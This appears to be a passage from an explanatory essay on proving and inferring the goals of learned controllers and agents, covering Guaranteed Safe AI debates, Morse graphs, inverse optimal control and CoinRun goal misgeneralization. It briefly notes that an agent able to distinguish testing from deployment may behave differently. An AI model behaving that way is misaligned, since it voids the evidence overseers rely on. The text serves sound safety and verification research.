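Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof from controllers to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in that model. A Lyapunov proof is a small instance of this scheme, with the dynamics f as the world model and convergence as the specification. Dalrymple led Safeguarded AI, a research program that the British funding agency ARIA set up to develop the idea.

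Critical infrastructure already has to meet strict standards. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical, and so should meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk or capability, they think the developer should have to provide evidence that a system meets those standards. They also argue that research could plausibly make safety guarantees feasible for systems that remain competitive.

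Max Tegmark defends a similar position in *Provably Safe AI*, where his example is a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated procedure turned the network into Python code, and the verification language Dafny then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. Tegmark calls this a toy example, but he wants the law to prohibit artificial general intelligence unless it has quantitative safety bounds, as it does with drugs.

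Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs need complete rules, which physics, chemistry and biology don't have. He adds that even with complete rules, it would be very hard to get sufficiently accurate models and data about the initial conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one type of proposal would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't see this as a substitute for work on the safety of general AI systems, partly because developers who built only such tools could not compete.

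The work on controllers suggests that the lack of complete rules does not by itself rule out a proof. A proof can cover a whole family of models, so it needs a true bound on the model's error rather than an exact model. Engineers can measure such a bound for a steering actuator. The objections are strongest for the effect of a new molecule on a cell, or of a persuasive text on its readers, because nobody knows how to state a bound for these that is both true and tight enough to prove anything useful.

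Supporters reply that the rare use of formal methods so far is a poor guide to the future, because more powerful adversaries will make guarantees more valuable and AI will make the mathematics easier. A language model has already written Lean proofs for LLM2Cert, which gives the second point some support. But making proofs easier to write doesn't supply a missing world model or specification. Addition is easy to specify because the output must equal the sum, but there is no comparable formula for "causes no serious harm".

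Chip designers compromise by using formal proofs for small parts of a design and randomized simulation for the whole. Similarly, an AI system that developers can only test as a whole could contain a proven component, such as a controller that keeps a machine within limits. Tegmark's comparison with drugs also fits this approach, since drug approval relies on trials rather than proofs. But a bound from trials, like the 3/n rule, holds only if the system behaves in use as it did in the tests, and an agent that can distinguish testing from use may behave differently.

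## Inferring what a learned agent steers toward

When nobody knows a learned agent's target, we have to infer it from the agent's behavior.

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from any start in a much larger set, despite disturbances along the way. Flint treats the agent and its surroundings as one system, so the definition applies to the closed loop. Builders working on a house, shut in with their materials, form an optimizing system because they would rebuild a wall that someone removed overnight. A set of bouncing billiard balls is not an optimizing system, since a small push changes where the balls come to rest.

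Flint notes that mathematicians call such a system a dynamical system with one or more attractors. An attractor is a set of states that no trajectory leaves once inside, and every trajectory that starts close enough to the set converges to it.

Flint's first example shows why a search for attractors has to cover many starting points. It is a short program that computes √2 by gradient descent on (x^2 - 2)^2, with the step

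next x = x - 0.004x(x^2 - 2).

If someone overwrites x while the program is running, x returns to √2 from some values but not all, though Flint writes that the initial estimate can be any number. The objective has a second minimum at -√2, and every start between about -15.8 and 0 ends up there. Beyond |x| ≈ 22.4, each step overshoots by more than the last and x diverges. Someone who tried only small positive numbers would see neither of these outcomes.

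### Finding attractors on a grid

A Morse graph is a map of a system's attractors. One can compute it without naming a target first, by dividing the state space into cells, working out which cells each cell can lead to, and looking for groups of cells that trajectories may never leave.

For example A, x' = -x + x^3, we use five cells between -1.25 and 1.25 and follow each cell for two units of time. The two cells on the left mirror the two on the right.

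| Cell | States after two time units | Cells it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| -0.25 to 0.25 | within 0.035 of 0 | itself |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.035 to 0.152 | middle cell |
| 0.75 to 1.25 | above 0.152, or already at infinity | itself, both cells above, outside |

The middle cell leads only to itself, so it contains an attractor. The cells next to it lead only to the middle cell, which proves that every trajectory starting with |x| ≤ 0.75 ends up there. The outer cells contain the equilibria at -1 and 1 and remain undecided. Smaller cells would bring the proven region closer to (-1, 1).

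We can also number the cells, with 0 for the middle cell and the outside, 1 for the cells next to the middle and 2 for the outer ones. The number never rises along a trajectory, so it works like a coarse Lyapunov function.

If the time step is too short, the graph can contain a recurrent cell in which no trajectory stays. After one unit of time, for example, the state that started at 0.75 has only reached 0.385, which is still in the cell from 0.25 to 0.75, so that cell seems to lead partly to itself.

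With more than one state variable, the next states of a cell's corners no longer bound where the rest of the cell goes. *Morse Graphs* (Vieira, Granados and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a margin. Let d be the diameter of a cell, and suppose one step multiplies the distance between two states by at most L. Every state in the cell is within d/2 of some corner, so its next state is within Ld/2 of that corner's next state. The method draws an arrow from the cell to every cell that intersects a ball of radius Ld/2 around a corner's next state.

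Cells that can all reach one another form a recurrent set. The Morse graph has one node for each recurrent set and shows which sets can lead to which. A node with no outgoing edges contains an attractor if L is a true bound. In practice L is usually an estimate, so the result is strong evidence but not a proof.

Vieira and colleagues need only short simulations from the corners of the cells, so the controller can be any network whose output changes continuously with its input. The table compares their method with an earlier neural Lyapunov function. The acrobot is a two-link arm with a motor only at the joint between the links.

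| Controller | States | True region found, Morse graph | True region found, neural V | Simulation steps, Morse graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, LQR | 2 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 6.6 million |
| Pendulum, learned | 2 | 98.5% | 30.2% | 6.6 million |
| Car, learned | 3 | 100% | 91.5% | 520 million |
| Car, LQR | 3 | 0% | 7.6% | 520 million |
| Acrobot, LQR | 4 | 96.4% | 89.1% | 1.1 billion |
| Acrobot, learned policy, then LQR | 4 | 98.8% | 13.8% | 2.1 billion |

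For the pendulum under LQR, the graph showed three attractors, only one of which was the upright position. The other two are presumably near the hanging position, where the motor pushes at its limit and cannot lift the pendulum further. When Vieira and colleagues raised the upper torque limit from 0.637 to 0.736, one of the extra attractors disappeared. A Lyapunov function for the upright position would have certified a region around it but would not have revealed the other two attractors.

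The grid was too coarse for the car under LQR. The method returned a single recurrent set that filled 74% of the state space, so the result gives almost no information about where the car goes.

A billion simulation steps is a lot for a system with four state variables. *Data-Efficient Characterization of the Global Dynamics of Robot Controllers with Confidence Guarantees* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, and computes the Morse graph from that model. For the learned car controller, 10,000 steps were enough to recover the whole region. The confidence level applies separately to the center of each cell, not to the graph as a whole. On the pendulum, the first model wrongly assigned 2% of the state space to the upright position, and removing these errors took 900 more trajectories.

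Errors in a fitted model can also create recurrent sets that don't exist. Rivas, Kalies and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Dynamics via Learned Hybrid Systems*, studied two genes that repress each other, so that one or the other ends up dominant. They expected three recurrent sets, one for each outcome and one for the boundary between them. The Gaussian process fitted to 50 trajectories produced 19, because it assumes smooth dynamics and this system switches abruptly. A model with built-in switches gave the right graph from the same data.

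### Robots with dozens of state variables

A grid is infeasible for a humanoid robot with 67 state variables, because even two cells per variable would give 2^67, or about 10^20, cells. In *MORALS*, Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2023) first compress the state. They train one network, the encoder, to map the state to two numbers, a second to reconstruct the state from them, and a third to predict how the two numbers change. They then compute a Morse graph for the two numbers.

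The table shows how well the resulting region predicts which starts succeed. Precision is the share of starts inside the region that succeed, and recall is the share of successful starts that lie inside it.

| Task | State variables | Starts that succeed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, LQR | 4 | 15–35% | 94% | 85% |
| Cart-pole, LQR | 5 | 15–35% | 86% | 77% |
| Humanoid standing up | 67 | 80–90% | 91% | 91% |
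| Three-fingered hand pushing a cube | 96 | 80–90% | 90% | 97% |
| Humanoid with limited speed | 67 | 50–65% | 78% | 96% |
| Three-fingered hand lifting a cube | 54 | 50–65% | 65% | 100% |

The 91% and 90% for the learned controllers on the humanoid and the hand are weaker evidence for the method than they seem, because most starts succeed anyway. When Vieira and colleagues compressed the humanoid's state to three numbers instead of two, the method put every valid state in the desired region and precision was 89%, so about 89 of 100 starts succeed. With two numbers, the region contains about 81 of those 89 successes and 8 of the 11 failures. The result for the humanoid with limited speed is better evidence, since precision there is clearly above the success rate.

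For the humanoid, the method found an undesired attractor, which corresponds to failing to stand up. But Vieira and colleagues restarted every run that showed fewer than two attractors, so we can't count the second attractor as a surprise. The full graph had 12 nodes, which they reduced to success, failure and undecided using labels that marked which final states counted as successes. Someone who didn't know the goal would lack these labels and have to interpret the 12 nodes by looking at the states in them.

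*V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to camera images. A single image doesn't show velocity, so it encodes short sequences of frames. With each sequence encoded as three latent numbers, the F-score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.64 to 0.84 over five controllers. For the humanoid, every start in the success region succeeded, although the region missed 27% of the successful starts. This region is arguably more useful than the original method's, which had a higher F-score but included most of the failures. With noisy images, the humanoid's F-score fell to 0.30. The training also pulls successful and failed trajectories into separate clusters, which makes two attractors more likely to appear.

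Bailon, Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space*, worked out when an attractor of the compressed model implies one in the real system. Let E be the encoder, f one step of the real system and g one step of the compressed model. Suppose that g maps a set N into itself with a margin τ, so that every point within τ of g(N) is still in N. If

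|g(E(x)) - E(f(x))| < τ for every real state x with E(x) in N,

then f maps the set of these states into itself too, and this set contains an attractor. The reason is that E(f(x)) is then within τ of g(N), and therefore in N.

This condition must hold at every state, and Bailon and colleagues say checking it is impossible or intractable in practice. In one of their examples, a three-variable population model, the compressed model had three attractors, but a direct computation found two. The third attractor vanished when they used a coarser grid. Its features were smaller than the model's error, so it is safest to ignore structure at that scale.

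Compression can also hide attractors. Suppose x1 halves at every step while x2 moves toward -1 or 1, whichever is closer, and the encoder keeps only x1. The condition holds exactly, and the compressed model has one attractor, at 0, but the real system has two.

### Targets that are cycles or lines

An attractor need not be a single state. If r is the distance from the origin and r' = r(1 - r^2), while the angle grows at a constant rate, every trajectory except the one at the origin approaches the circle r = 1 and keeps going around it. The function V = (r^2 - 1)^2 is zero on the whole circle, and

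V' = -4r^2 (r^2 - 1)^2,

so it certifies the circle as the target. It gives no information about what happens on the circle, such as the direction of travel.

The learned car controller in *Morse Graphs* at first appeared to have such a target. On a coarse grid, its attractor was a ring, because a car that arrives with the wrong orientation drives a loop to correct it. A finer grid showed that the loops end, and the attractor shrank to a set containing the goal.

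A designer's goal may also fail to be an attractor. A lunar lander should reach zero height and zero speed with any amount of fuel left, so its goal is a line of states. This line isn't an attractor, and the method based on Gaussian processes wrongly assigned between 1% and 22% of the state space to it. Under a standard hand-designed controller, the car drives away from the goal when it starts in some states close to it, because it cannot reverse.

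### Reading a cost from V

Once we know where the agent settles, we may want to know how it ranks the other states. V seems to provide this ranking, because it gives every state a number that falls on the way to the target. Zubov's construction gets V by adding up a chosen running cost. Conversely, any Lyapunov function V is the total future cost if the running cost is -V'. In 1964, Rudolf Kalman asked the harder question of when a given linear controller is optimal for some cost, a problem known as inverse optimal control.

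Three Lyapunov functions for example A are x^2, the exact solution -ln(1 - x^2) from Zubov's equation, and a lopsided function that equals x^2 for positive x and 4x^2 for negative x. All three fall along every trajectory in (-1, 1) and certify the same target, 0.

| | x^2 | -ln(1 - x^2) | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|---|
| V at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| V at -0.4 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Running cost at 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
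| Running cost at 0.9 | 0.31 | 1.62 | 0.31 |

The first two functions rank -0.4 as better than 0.5, and the lopsided one does the reverse. We can't tell from the agent's behavior which ranking is right, because no trajectory crosses 0, so the agent never moves from one of these states to the other. Any valid V must be lower at a later state on a trajectory than at an earlier one, but it can order states on different trajectories in many ways.

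Two functions that rank all states the same way can still imply different costs. The cost per unit of time implied by x^2 is lower at x = 0.9 than at x = 0.5, while the cost implied by -ln(1 - x^2) is more than three times as high at 0.9 as at 0.5.

We might hope that optimality narrows this down. Suppose that the agent minimizes the total of q(x) + r(x)u^2, where q is the cost of being in a state and r > 0 sets the price of acting. For the plant x' = x^3 + u, the best action is u = -V_x/(2r), where V_x is the slope of V. The policy u = -x is therefore optimal only if V_x = 2rx, and the total cost then works out if

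q = r x^2 (1 - 2x^2).

With r = 1 we get V = x^2. The lopsided function corresponds to r = 1 on the right and r = 4 on the left, and -ln(1 - x^2) corresponds to r = 1/(1 - x^2). So the same policy is optimal for all three cost functions, at least while |x| < 0.71. If we knew r, the penalty on acting, V would follow from the policy in this example. But we have to assume r, because the agent's trajectories alone don't reveal it.

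Beyond |x| = 0.71, q is negative, so the cost would reward the agent for being far from the target. In general, q is positive exactly where V would still decrease if every action were half as strong. At half strength, the policy gives x' = x^3 - x/2, whose solutions converge to 0 only from |x| < 0.71. A policy can therefore stabilize a system without being optimal for any sensible cost of this form.

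If the agent was trained with reinforcement learning, its value network may contain more information about the training cost, although a discounted value function can rise on the way to the target.

### How much of the decrease is due to the agent

An attractor is a property of the closed loop, which includes both the agent and its environment, so it may have little to do with the agent. For example, a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl without any agent steering it.

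As an illustration, we can split V' into a part from the plant and a part from the policy. For example A with V = x^2,

V' = 2x · x^3 + 2x · (-x) = 2x^4 - 2x^2.

The plant contributes +2x^4 to V' and pushes the state away from 0. The policy contributes -2x^2, which outweighs the plant's term when 0 < |x| < 1. If the plant is instead x' = -x + x^3 + u and the policy does nothing, the policy's contribution to V' is zero. The closed loop is still the same, with the same attractor, region of attraction and Lyapunov functions, so analyzing the closed loop alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

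The split is not an established measure of agency, and it can mislead. For a mass with x1' = x2, x2' = u, the policy u = -x1 - x2 and V = (x1^2 + x2^2)/2, the plant's part of V' is x1 x2 and the policy's part is -x1 x2 - x2^2. At (1, -1), the plant's part is -1 and the policy's part is 0, so the whole decrease in V seems to come from the plant. But if the mass started at rest, it is moving toward the target only because the policy accelerated it earlier. The split also depends on which action counts as doing nothing, which is unclear for a motor with a built-in spring.

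Flint's essay suggests experiments that avoid some of these problems. One is to put a barrier in the valley. A ball rolling on its own stops at the barrier, but a capable robot lifts the ball over it. Another is to test for what Flint calls retargetability, meaning that a tiny change to the system gives it a different target. Changing a few memory registers can make a robot carry a vase to a new place, whereas sending a ball to a new place requires a different valley. In example A, the policy u = -(x - 0.3) - 0.027 moves the attractor to 0.3 without changing the plant.

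These tests require intervening in the system, and they aren't yet a general method. *Defining optimization*, a research group's description of the problem, says the group is still looking for practical ways to calculate an optimization's strength, robustness and target.

### Lyapunov functions fitted to demonstrations

The closest working use of these ideas is in robots that learn from people. Mohammad Khansari-Zadeh and Aude Billard fitted a control Lyapunov function to recorded reaching motions and used it to correct a robot's imitation of those motions, so that the robot always arrives at the endpoint. A control Lyapunov function requires only that at every state some available action decreases V.

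*Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) interprets the learned function V as a person's approximate value function. The method learns V and a control law together from human demonstrations of movement toward a goal. The resulting trajectories reflected preferences shown in the demonstrations, such as the route people took. In *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (2018), the learner instead queries a demonstrator for actions in particular states. The demonstrator can be an optimizing controller that needs a lot of computation or, under some assumptions, a human operator.

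In all three cases, the researchers already know the endpoint or the reference motion. The fitted V helps a robot get there in a way similar to the demonstrations, but it isn't evidence about how the demonstrator would rank states that the demonstrations don't connect.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which an agent runs through a level, avoiding obstacles, to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This makes CoinRun a good test, because researchers know the reward but the agent learned something else.

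Let x be the agent's position, c the coin's position and e the end of the level. In every training level c = e, so |x - c| and |x - e| are equal. Both fall along every successful training run, apart from detours around obstacles. More training data of the same kind or a better method for fitting V therefore cannot distinguish between them.

If the coin is now at 40 in a level of length 100 and the agent runs from 0 to 100, its distance to the end, |x - e|, falls throughout, while its distance to the coin, |x - c|, falls to 0 and then rises to 60. This single run rules out the coin as the place where the agent settles. The end of the level and the wall are still in the same place, so separating them would require moving the wall.

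An agent's trajectory is better evidence of what it steers toward than its success rate. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent didn't seek out randomly placed coins and kept moving right past them. It still collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, which could look like trying to reach the coin and often failing, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the trained agent having learned to avoid monsters and lava.

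Varying the training levels changes what the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin less often when more of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough to make the agent pursue coins anywhere. An analyst studying a finished agent can't assume its training was this varied and has to vary the test environment instead, which requires guessing which features might matter.

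### Agents that don't settle

The best argument for looking for attractors is that it requires neither a theory of the agent's inner workings nor a list of goals to test. One simulates the closed loop from many starting states and sees where it goes. This can reveal a target nobody had thought of, like the pendulum's two extra resting positions. The result can also be tested, since new starting states in the same region should lead to the same place.

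But all this assumes that the agent settles somewhere, and Aladin and colleagues list fixed regions of attraction as a limitation of their method. For an agent with memory, the attractor may be a cycle through physical states and memories. A delivery robot that alternates between a warehouse and a shop never settles in one place, and a V that is zero along its whole route doesn't show that the robot's purpose is to deliver goods.

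A changing goal is manageable if we can observe it. If an agent follows an instruction g with x' = -(x - g), then the target is g, and V = (x - g)^2 falls at the rate 2(x - g)^2 as long as g stays constant. If g is hidden in the agent's memory and changes before x gets close to it, the trajectory may look aimless. An analyst who records only x will not find a useful V, even though the agent always has a definite goal.

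Other goals have no endpoint. An agent that accumulates as much money as possible never reaches a state where it stops, so there is no attractor to find, even though its behavior is easy to predict. One can sometimes look for convergence in different variables, such as the agent's share of all available money, but choosing them already requires a good guess about the agent's goal.
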